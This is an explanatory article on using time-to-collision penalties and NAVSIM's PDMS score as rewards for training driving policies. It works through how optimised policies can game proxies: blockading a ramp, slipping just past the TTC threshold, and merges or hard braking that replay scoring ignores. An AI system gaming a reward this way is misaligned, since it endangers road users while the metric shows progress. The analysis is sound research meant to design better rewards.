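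This experiment is an analogy for crash risk, not evidence about it, because the proxy is speed and the harm is delay. It illustrates how a reward can improve when a policy moves a problem to people who have little weight in the formula. In another version, the reward measured speed only near the merge, and the policies again did worse on the true aim. Pan and colleagues call this an error of scope and compare it to a city that monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A TTC term that covers only the car ahead has a similarly narrow scope.

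In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the blocked ramp to show how a sensible proxy can fail once a policy optimises it. When simulated cars follow a human-like policy, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But when a policy was trained to maximise speed, total journey time was about 25 times as long as under the human-like policy. They then penalised the policy for reaching situations that the human-like policy rarely reaches, such as standing on a ramp indefinitely. With the best version of this penalty, total journey time was about half that of the human-like policy, even though the policy was still rewarded for speed.

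Adding the Flow headway penalty to the speed reward would not discourage the blockade, because a stationary car has no finite headway and so incurs no penalty. Describing the right distance objective might not be easy either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model detailed descriptions of two objectives for this traffic task and asked it to write a reward function for each. They measured how closely each function's ranking of simulated drives matched the ranking by the real objective, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The score was 1.00 for speed alone and 0.17 for speed combined with safe distances.

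Ibork and colleagues address blocked ramps with a merging reward that penalises long queues on both roads, and penalises a merging car more heavily as it nears the end of its lane. This encourages the car to merge, but also to accept tighter gaps, so the penalties for getting close to cars in the target lane become more important.

### People on foot and on bicycles

TTC works best when two cars share a lane, but pedestrians cross lanes and can stop, start or turn within a single step. No study appears to have measured how adding a TTC penalty during training changes the way a policy treats pedestrians, so the next example is only arithmetic.

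A car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 30 m from the point where a pedestrian is about to cross. The pedestrian is 2 m from the edge of the car's path, which is 1.8 m wide, and walks at 1.2 m/s. At these speeds, the pedestrian will be in the path from 1.67 s to 3.17 s and the car will arrive after 3 s, so they are on a collision course with a TTC of 3 s. If the car slows to 9.4 m/s, it will arrive after 3.19 s and miss the pedestrian by 0.02 s. TTC is then undefined and the penalty drops to zero, even though this is a near miss. Post-encroachment time would measure this margin, but only after the car has passed. A designer could predict it during the encounter or add a safety buffer around the pedestrian. Either would make it harder for the car to avoid the penalty by slowing only slightly.

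Steering can remove a penalty in the same way. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a van parked 20 m ahead, with a cyclist riding alongside at the same speed, 1.5 m away. Frontal TTC is 2 s. If the car moves 1 m towards the cyclist, the van is no longer in its path and frontal TTC becomes undefined. The cyclist now has 0.5 m of space, but once the car straightens, the two travel in parallel, so their TTC is undefined too. Even a reward based on TTC to every road user would therefore be higher in the new position.

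In Li and Okhrin's tests, the policy trained without a risk penalty came up behind a cyclist on a two-way road, with a TTC of 3.2 s and heavy traffic in the opposite lane. It steered to one side, which made TTC infinite, and immediately tried to overtake with very little room between the car and the cyclist. The policy hadn't trained on TTC, so a TTC penalty didn't cause this behaviour, but such a penalty would have rewarded steering aside and then been zero during the close pass. The policy trained on everyone's risk stayed behind the cyclist.

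Equal TTC values can also hide very unequal injuries. Li and Okhrin estimate harm from the change in speed that a crash causes, which for road user A is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\, v_{impact}$$

where *m* is mass and $v_{impact}$ is the speed at which the two come together. Take a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s, with something stationary 20 m ahead. TTC is 2 s whatever is there.

| What the car would hit | Its change in speed | The car's change in speed |
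|---|---|---|
| A car of the same mass | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| A pedestrian weighing 75 kg | 9.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

The real difference is greater because a pedestrian has no seat belt or bodywork for protection. A reward based only on harm to the ego vehicle's occupants would strongly favor hitting the pedestrian.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested what happens when a reward leaves out people outside cars. One experiment compared three rewards, with all collision penalties removed, in a simulated town with 20 other cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 cyclists and 20 motorcyclists. Hitting a car still ended the drive, but hitting anyone else had no consequence. One of the rewards came from a model that compares a bird's-eye view of the scene with text. It rewarded the policy when the scene resembled a clear road without car accidents and penalised it when the scene resembled two cars that had collided. The policy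 trained on this reward was the best at avoiding cars, with a collision in 17% of recent drives at the end of training. It also hit the most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, an average of 608 over the whole of training, compared with 556 and 476 for the other two.

A reward that defines danger in terms of cars may therefore do little to protect other road users. But the evidence is weak because each average comes from three training runs, and the standard deviation for the policy with the fewest collisions was 176. None of the three rewards used TTC, and they differed in much more than which road users they covered.

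### Who should count, and how much?

Some designers give pedestrians extra weight in the crash penalty. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) doubles the collision penalty when a vehicle hits a pedestrian, and Li and Okhrin subtract 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. Neither study isolates the effect of the extra weight. The weight can also have little influence once crashes become rare in training, so if pedestrians deserve more weight, the near-miss term should include it too.

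Counting everyone's speed change equally gives the pedestrian no extra protection. In the table above, the two changes add up to 10 m/s whether the car hits a pedestrian or another car. The harm formula in the three-car case has the same property. To give the pedestrian more protection, harm has to grow faster than the change in speed. Squaring each change before adding them gives 50 for the two cars and about 91 for the car and the pedestrian. Li and Okhrin use an S-shaped curve, which has a similar effect at low speeds but flattens out at high ones.

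The effect of Li and Okhrin's penalty for everyone's risk depends heavily on how the formula combines individual risks. One part is the average risk, so a pedestrian with a risk of 0.5 adds 0.25 if one other road user is present and safe, but only 0.05 if nine are. Another part penalises differences in risk, which a policy can reduce by endangering whoever is safest. If the pedestrian's risk is 0.3 and the ego vehicle's is 0.1, the average and the difference add up to 0.4. Raising the ego vehicle's risk to 0.3 lowers that total to 0.3, although the pedestrian is no safer. A third part penalises the worst possible harm regardless of its probability, so it would not necessarily prevent this. These examples follow from the formula with equal weights, and Li and Okhrin don't report a policy that lowered its penalty this way.

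Other designs weight drivers by how they behave or by who has priority. In *Trust-MARL* (2025), each vehicle's own safety term covers only the gap in front, but its reward also includes its neighbours' rewards, weighted by their expected cooperativeness. A driver who seems unlikely to make room therefore counts for less, even though that driver may be the most likely to be in a collision with the vehicle. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) bases the collision penalty on right of way, so a merging car receives a larger penalty than the motorway car it hits.

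Right of way is a sensible basis for weighting risk in merging, because the trailing driver has done nothing to create the danger. It works badly for pedestrians, since someone who steps into the road without priority would count for less and still suffer nearly all of the injury. For a reward term meant to reduce harm, expected injury seems the better basis for the weights, with right of way deciding between road users who would be hurt about equally.

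## What happens when a benchmark's time-to-collision score becomes the reward?

Several research groups now train driving policies using as the reward the score from the benchmark that will rank them. The benchmark is usually NAVSIM, and TTC makes up a large part of its score. The score was meant for comparing planners, which are policies that output a path for the car to follow. A flaw in the score does limited damage when the score only ranks planners built for other goals. Training on the score is riskier because it favours any plan that scores well, even if the flaw is the reason.

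### How NAVSIM scores a plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the benchmark with about 103,000 training scenes and 12,000 test scenes, taken from recordings of real urban driving. In each scene, the planner receives camera images and the car's current motion, then outputs a path for the next 4 s, which it cannot revise later. The software simulates the car following this path in steps of 0.1 s, while every other road user repeats its recorded movements.

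The PDM Score (PDMS) combines five results:

$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist and the rules blame it for the crash. It is 0.5 for hitting a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise.
- **DAC** (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
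- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could cover safely. It ranges from 0 to 1.
- **TTC** is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
- **C** (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark averages the score over all scenes and usually reports it out of 100. The extended version, EPDMS, adds multipliers for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). It also adds lane keeping (LK) and splits comfort into two parts (HC and EC):

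$$EPDMS = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) made two further changes. The planner now automatically passes any check that the recorded human driver failed. It must also complete a second stage, continuing from artificial scenes placed around the point the human driver reached after 4 s. The scenes nearest the end of the planner's first path count most, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the standard test scenes use only one stage, while a harder set uses both.

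### The time-to-collision test

At each 0.1 s step of the simulated path, the software projects the ego vehicle straight ahead at its current speed and checks whether it would overlap another road user. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) gives a projection step of 0.3 s and a passing threshold of TTC above 0.9 s, while *iPad* (2025) gives the threshold as 1 s. Both probably describe the same test, since 0.9 s is the last multiple of 0.3 s within one second. A single overlap anywhere along the path sets the TTC score to 0 for the whole plan.

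Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics*, which documents an adaptation of the score for open-source driving software, describes the full test. The test projects only the ego vehicle forward and places other road users at their recorded positions for that future moment. If the lead car braked in the recording, the test therefore takes up to 0.9 s of that braking into account. This differs from the usual definition of TTC, in which both road users keep their speed.

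The test ignores several kinds of overlap:

- with anything behind the ego vehicle, meaning more than 150° from its heading;
- with anything to the side, between 30° and 150°, unless the ego vehicle is at an intersection, across two lanes or partly off the drivable area;
- with anything that has already collided with the ego vehicle;
- with anything at all while the ego vehicle is stationary.

The collision check has a similar exception for contact at the side. The car in the previous section moves towards a cyclist to avoid a parked van. If it stays within one lane, away from an intersection, and its side brushes the moving cyclist, neither the collision nor the TTC lowers its score under the published rules.

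### What a pass is worth

Failing the TTC test lowers PDMS by 5/12, or 0.42, which is as much as losing all progress. In EPDMS, each lowers the score by 5/16. A margin beyond the threshold earns nothing in either version. The next table compares five plans that stay on the road, avoid collisions and pass the comfort test:

| Plan | Progress (EP) | Lowest TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 3 s | 0.917 |
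| Closer | 0.9 | 1.5 s | 0.958 |
| Just inside the limit | 1.0 | 1.0 s | 1.000 |
| Just outside the limit | 1.0 | 0.8 s | 0.583 |
| Parked | 0 | none | 0.583 |

If the other results are equal, a plan that is certain to fail the TTC test can't outscore one that passes, however much more progress it makes. But a planner can rarely predict with certainty what other drivers will do. A faster plan with a 10% chance of failing the test scores higher on average if it adds more than 10 percentage points of progress.

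A planner can also make up for a higher crash risk with more progress. Raising the chance of a collision by one percentage point lowers the expected score by about 0.01, which 2.3 percentage points of progress offset. At one collision per 100 four-second plans, a car would crash about every seven minutes.

The short horizon can also let dangerous plans score well. For example, a plan might hold 20 m/s towards a stationary queue and end 18.1 m short of it. The last projection covers 18 m, so the plan passes by 10 cm and can earn a perfect score. To stop in the remaining distance, the car would have to brake at 11 m/s², more than most cars can manage.

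On the road, the planner would replan long before then. In training, though, each scene starts from where the human driver was, so the policy never has to deal with the situation its own last plan created. The second stage of EPDMS is meant to test this kind of recovery, but Cao and colleagues only used starting points whose motion history was within 1 m/s of the human driver's speed. If the human had slowed for the queue, the second stage would not include a car arriving at 20 m/s.

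### What recorded traffic hides

A recorded car following the ego vehicle does not react to it. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s with a recorded car 10 m behind it, and the plan builds up to braking at 4 m/s². The recorded car carries on at 15 m/s and hits the ego vehicle within 3 s. The score doesn't change, because hits from behind never count against the ego vehicle. This exemption is hard to avoid, since a real driver would have braked, but it means the score can't distinguish braking that a follower could easily handle from braking that would cause a crash.

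Only the comfort term discourages hard braking. Autoware Foundation lists the braking limit as 4.05 m/s², and exceeding it lowers PDMS by 2/12. If exceeding the limit prevents a TTC failure, the plan still gains a net 0.25, however close the car behind is.

A tight merge can go unpenalised in the same way. In the previous section's example, the ego vehicle joins a motorway at 20 m/s, 18 m ahead of a car travelling at 26 m/s. In a replay, the trailing car reaches the ego vehicle after 3 s and drives through it. Neither the collision check nor the TTC test counts this, so the merge can get a perfect score.

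Replay can also be too strict. If the ego vehicle enters an intersection just ahead of a crossing car, a real driver in that car might slow down, but the recorded car may drive into the ego vehicle's side. Under the rules, the ego vehicle is then at fault.

According to the benchmark's paper, the score gives little importance to what happens behind the car, which may be why a planner with only a forward view scored 83.8, almost the same as the 84.0 of the best planners with lidar or all-around cameras. Two of the policies described below, ExploreVLA and ZTRS, were trained without any rear view, so they could not have learned to respond to a vehicle behind them even if the reward had included one.

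The choice of scenes narrows the test further. The benchmark leaves out scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8. Since a plan that fails the TTC test scores at most 0.583, this removes every scene in which the human failed that test. Humans failed it in about 2% of the unfiltered scenes, and some of those failures were probably due to errors in the data. The benchmark also leaves out scenes in which holding speed and direction scores above 0.8, which removes much of the fast, straight driving where tailgating would matter most.

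In the second version of NAVSIM, surrounding vehicles adjust their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians replay their recorded movements. A simulated vehicle behind the ego vehicle can therefore brake for it, but EPDMS has no term for how hard that vehicle has to brake. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) still describes the first stage as non-reactive, so published EPDMS scores may differ in whether the surrounding traffic reacted to the ego vehicle.

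### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning is simpler here than in earlier sections, because the policy makes only one decision per scene and receives its score at once. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy proposes several plans for the same scene, and the software scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

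$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes plans with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If the group consists of the first three plans in the table above, their values are −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the policy learns to avoid the careful plan and prefer the one with a TTC of 1 s. If the group also includes the plan with a TTC of 0.8 s, that plan gets −1.7 and the other three get positive values, and the fastest of those three still gets the highest. Good planners already pass the TTC test in about 95% of scenes, so many groups will contain no failure, and in those groups the plans' scores will differ mainly because of progress.

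*ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train a model that first learned to imitate human drivers. The reward is PDMS plus a bonus for unfamiliar plans. The model also predicts future camera images, and the bonus is larger when those predictions are more uncertain. Only plans with a high PDMS are eligible for the bonus, a restriction meant to keep exploration safe. The finished system scores 93.7 on PDMS and 88.8 on EPDMS.

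PDMS is least reliable for unfamiliar plans, which weakens this safeguard. The further the ego vehicle departs from what the human driver did, the less likely other road users would have moved as they did in the recording. A surprising merge could therefore earn both a full score and the bonus.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, present ZTRS, which learns from EPDMS without imitating the human driver in each scene. It chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 four-second paths. Because the list is fixed, the software can score every path in every scene once and reuse the results, which comes to about 1.7 billion scores for the full training set. Training then adjusts the probability of all the paths together:

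$$g = \sum_{a} \Psi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing path *a* in scene *s*. To calculate $\Psi$, the method takes the path's EPDMS, subtracts 0.2 if the path is too inconsistent with the previous one, and rescales the result to have a mean of zero. The method doesn't have to find good paths by chance, because it considers even those the policy would almost never choose. Human driving still has some influence, because the list of paths comes from recorded trajectories.

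On the harder NAVSIM scenes, ZTRS beat a strong earlier planner by 3.8 EPDMS points with one image network and 2.8 with another. ZTRS was trained on EPDMS, so these gains have the circularity problem described earlier.

Published results for a planner called DiffusionDrive give a rough idea of which parts of the score improve. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, list the original, which learned by imitation, alongside a second version that adds reinforcement learning:

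| Result on NAVSIM | Original | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Drivable area | 96.2 | 97.9 |
| TTC | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Progress | 82.2 | 87.5 |
| PDMS | 88.1 | 91.2 |

The TTC and collision results barely changed, while progress rose by more than 5 points. One would expect this from the scoring rule, but the second version also chooses from 800 candidate plans instead of 20, so reinforcement learning was not the only difference.

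*S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting each part's average score into the PDMS formula to work out how much that part contributed. For the original DiffusionDrive, this would give a PDMS of 85.4 instead of 88.1, because the formula applies to each scene separately and failures tend to occur together. A plan that has already scored 0 for a collision loses nothing more by failing the TTC test.

### Has a policy learned to exploit the TTC test?

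FlowR2A provides the closest evidence. It does not use reinforcement learning. Instead, it learns which plans go with which scores, and a user can then ask it for a plan with a particular PDMS. Its creators observe that high-scoring plans often lie right at the edge of a pass-or-fail rule, where a small error turns a pass into a failure. They varied the requested score and had the system produce one plan per scene:

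| Result | 0.90 requested | 0.95 requested | 1.00 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| TTC | 96.4 | 95.6 | 92.6 |
| Progress | 75.9 | 85.1 | 88.4 |
| Actual PDMS | 87.1 | 90.3 | 89.6 |

Asking the system for a score of 1.00 instead of 0.90 raised the TTC failure rate from 3.6% to 7.4% and also increased collisions. The actual score was still 2.5 points higher, because the plans made more progress. But the actual score fell as the requested score rose from 0.95 to 1.00, so plans that go past the TTC limit do get penalised. The system had been trained on the projected collision time at each moment of the plan, instead of a single TTC result, to help it locate that limit more accurately.

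A second experiment shows that PDMS barely reflects this trade-off. The full system generates 60 plans and picks the best according to its own predicted scores. Tripling the weight of TTC in that choice raised the TTC result from 96.0 to 97.1 and the collision result from 98.8 to 99.1, which means about a quarter fewer collisions. But progress fell from 90.1 to 88.0, and PDMS fell from 92.8 to 92.6.

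None of these studies documents a policy that learned to exploit the TTC test, for example by keeping just above 0.9 s or by braking hard in front of a follower. Such exploitation is still an inference from the formula, supported by FlowR2A's plans near the edge. A cluster of plans with a TTC just over the threshold would be direct evidence, but the published tables give only the share of plans that passed.

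### Do the gains carry over to interactive traffic?

Cao and colleagues compared the EPDMS scores of 83 planners with their results in nuPlan, where the other vehicles react. The correlation was 0.89 with two stages and 0.83 with one. This is encouraging, but some agreement is expected because nuPlan's own score also contains TTC, progress and comfort. In addition, most of the planners followed fixed rules or had learned by imitation. The blocked motorway ramp in the previous section showed that two quantities can correlate under ordinary driving but stop correlating once a policy optimises one of them.

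Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used a more independent test. They collected published results for eight methods on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator with traffic that reacts. Bench2Drive's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. PDMS ranked the methods in nearly the same order as this score, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The parts of PDMS did less well on their own:

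| NAVSIM result | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| TTC | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

With only eight methods, a correlation of 0.59 would arise by chance about one time in eight. The TTC correlation also depends heavily on one method, SafeDrive, which had the best TTC result but came fifth in the interactive test. Without SafeDrive, it rises to about 0.8. Leaving TTC and comfort out of PDMS did not change the overall correlation of 0.90, probably because the eight methods had similar results on both.

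Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to penalties for driving too slowly. That is doubtful, because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. They more plausibly suggest that a planner that keeps well away from other road users scores well against recorded traffic but gets stuck when it has to negotiate a gap. They also point out that replay penalizes tight cut-ins too little, since the other driver never has to brake or swerve.

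Their comparison is between methods and doesn't isolate the effect of training on the score. ZTRS offers more direct evidence because it learned from EPDMS and then drove in HUGSIM, an interactive simulator built from real camera images. Of HUGSIM's 345 scenarios, 170 are hard or extreme, and the extreme ones include aggressive vehicles. ZTRS had the best HUGSIM results reported at the time, and the ZTRS paper concludes that the model is not merely "hacking" the reward.

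That conclusion seems fair for general driving ability. It is weaker for TTC, since HUGSIM's score also includes a TTC test, along with collisions, drivable area and comfort. ZTRS also chooses its final path by combining the trained policy with separate predictions of each part of EPDMS, so the result is not due to the policy alone. We also can't tell from a good overall HUGSIM score whether the cars behind had to brake harder.

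### Setting a limit instead of a weight

PDMS fixes the value of a TTC failure at 5/12 and accepts whatever failure rate results. Constrained training works the other way round. The designer chooses the highest acceptable failure rate *d*, and training looks for the policy with the best reward that stays within it:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[V] \le d$$

Here *R* is the reward without the TTC part, and *V* is 1 if a plan fails the test and 0 if it passes. The software trains the policy on $R - \lambda V$ and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as it goes:

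$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{V} - d)\right)$$

$\bar{V}$ is the current failure rate and $\eta$ sets how quickly the multiplier changes. If the limit is 2% and the policy fails in 5% of scenes, $\lambda$ rises and the penalty for each failure grows. Once the rate drops below 2%, $\lambda$ falls. A limit such as "no more than 2 plans in 100" is also easier to discuss and justify than a weight of 5.

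With GRPO, calculating $R - \lambda V$ for each plan first and then standardising the result once keeps the trade-off between reward and failures the same in every group. If the software instead standardises reward and failures separately before combining them, the same failure counts for much less in a difficult scene, where many plans fail. For example, a failed plan's standardised failure value is 2.6 if it is the only failure in a group of eight, but only 1 if four of the eight fail, so $\lambda$ no longer has a consistent meaning.

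Li and Okhrin's full system, described in the previous section, similarly adjusts its penalty, and at its strictest limit it protected others better than a fixed penalty did. However, it limited estimated risk rather than failures of a TTC test.

A limit on the average can still leave failures concentrated in a few kinds of scene. If merges make up one scene in 20, a policy that fails in 2% of all scenes might fail in 40% of merges. Separate limits for merges and other difficult situations would prevent this, but no limit covers what the test leaves out. A plan with a TTC of 1 s still passes, and a follower's emergency braking is ignored unless the designer measures it in traffic that reacts and sets a separate limit for it.
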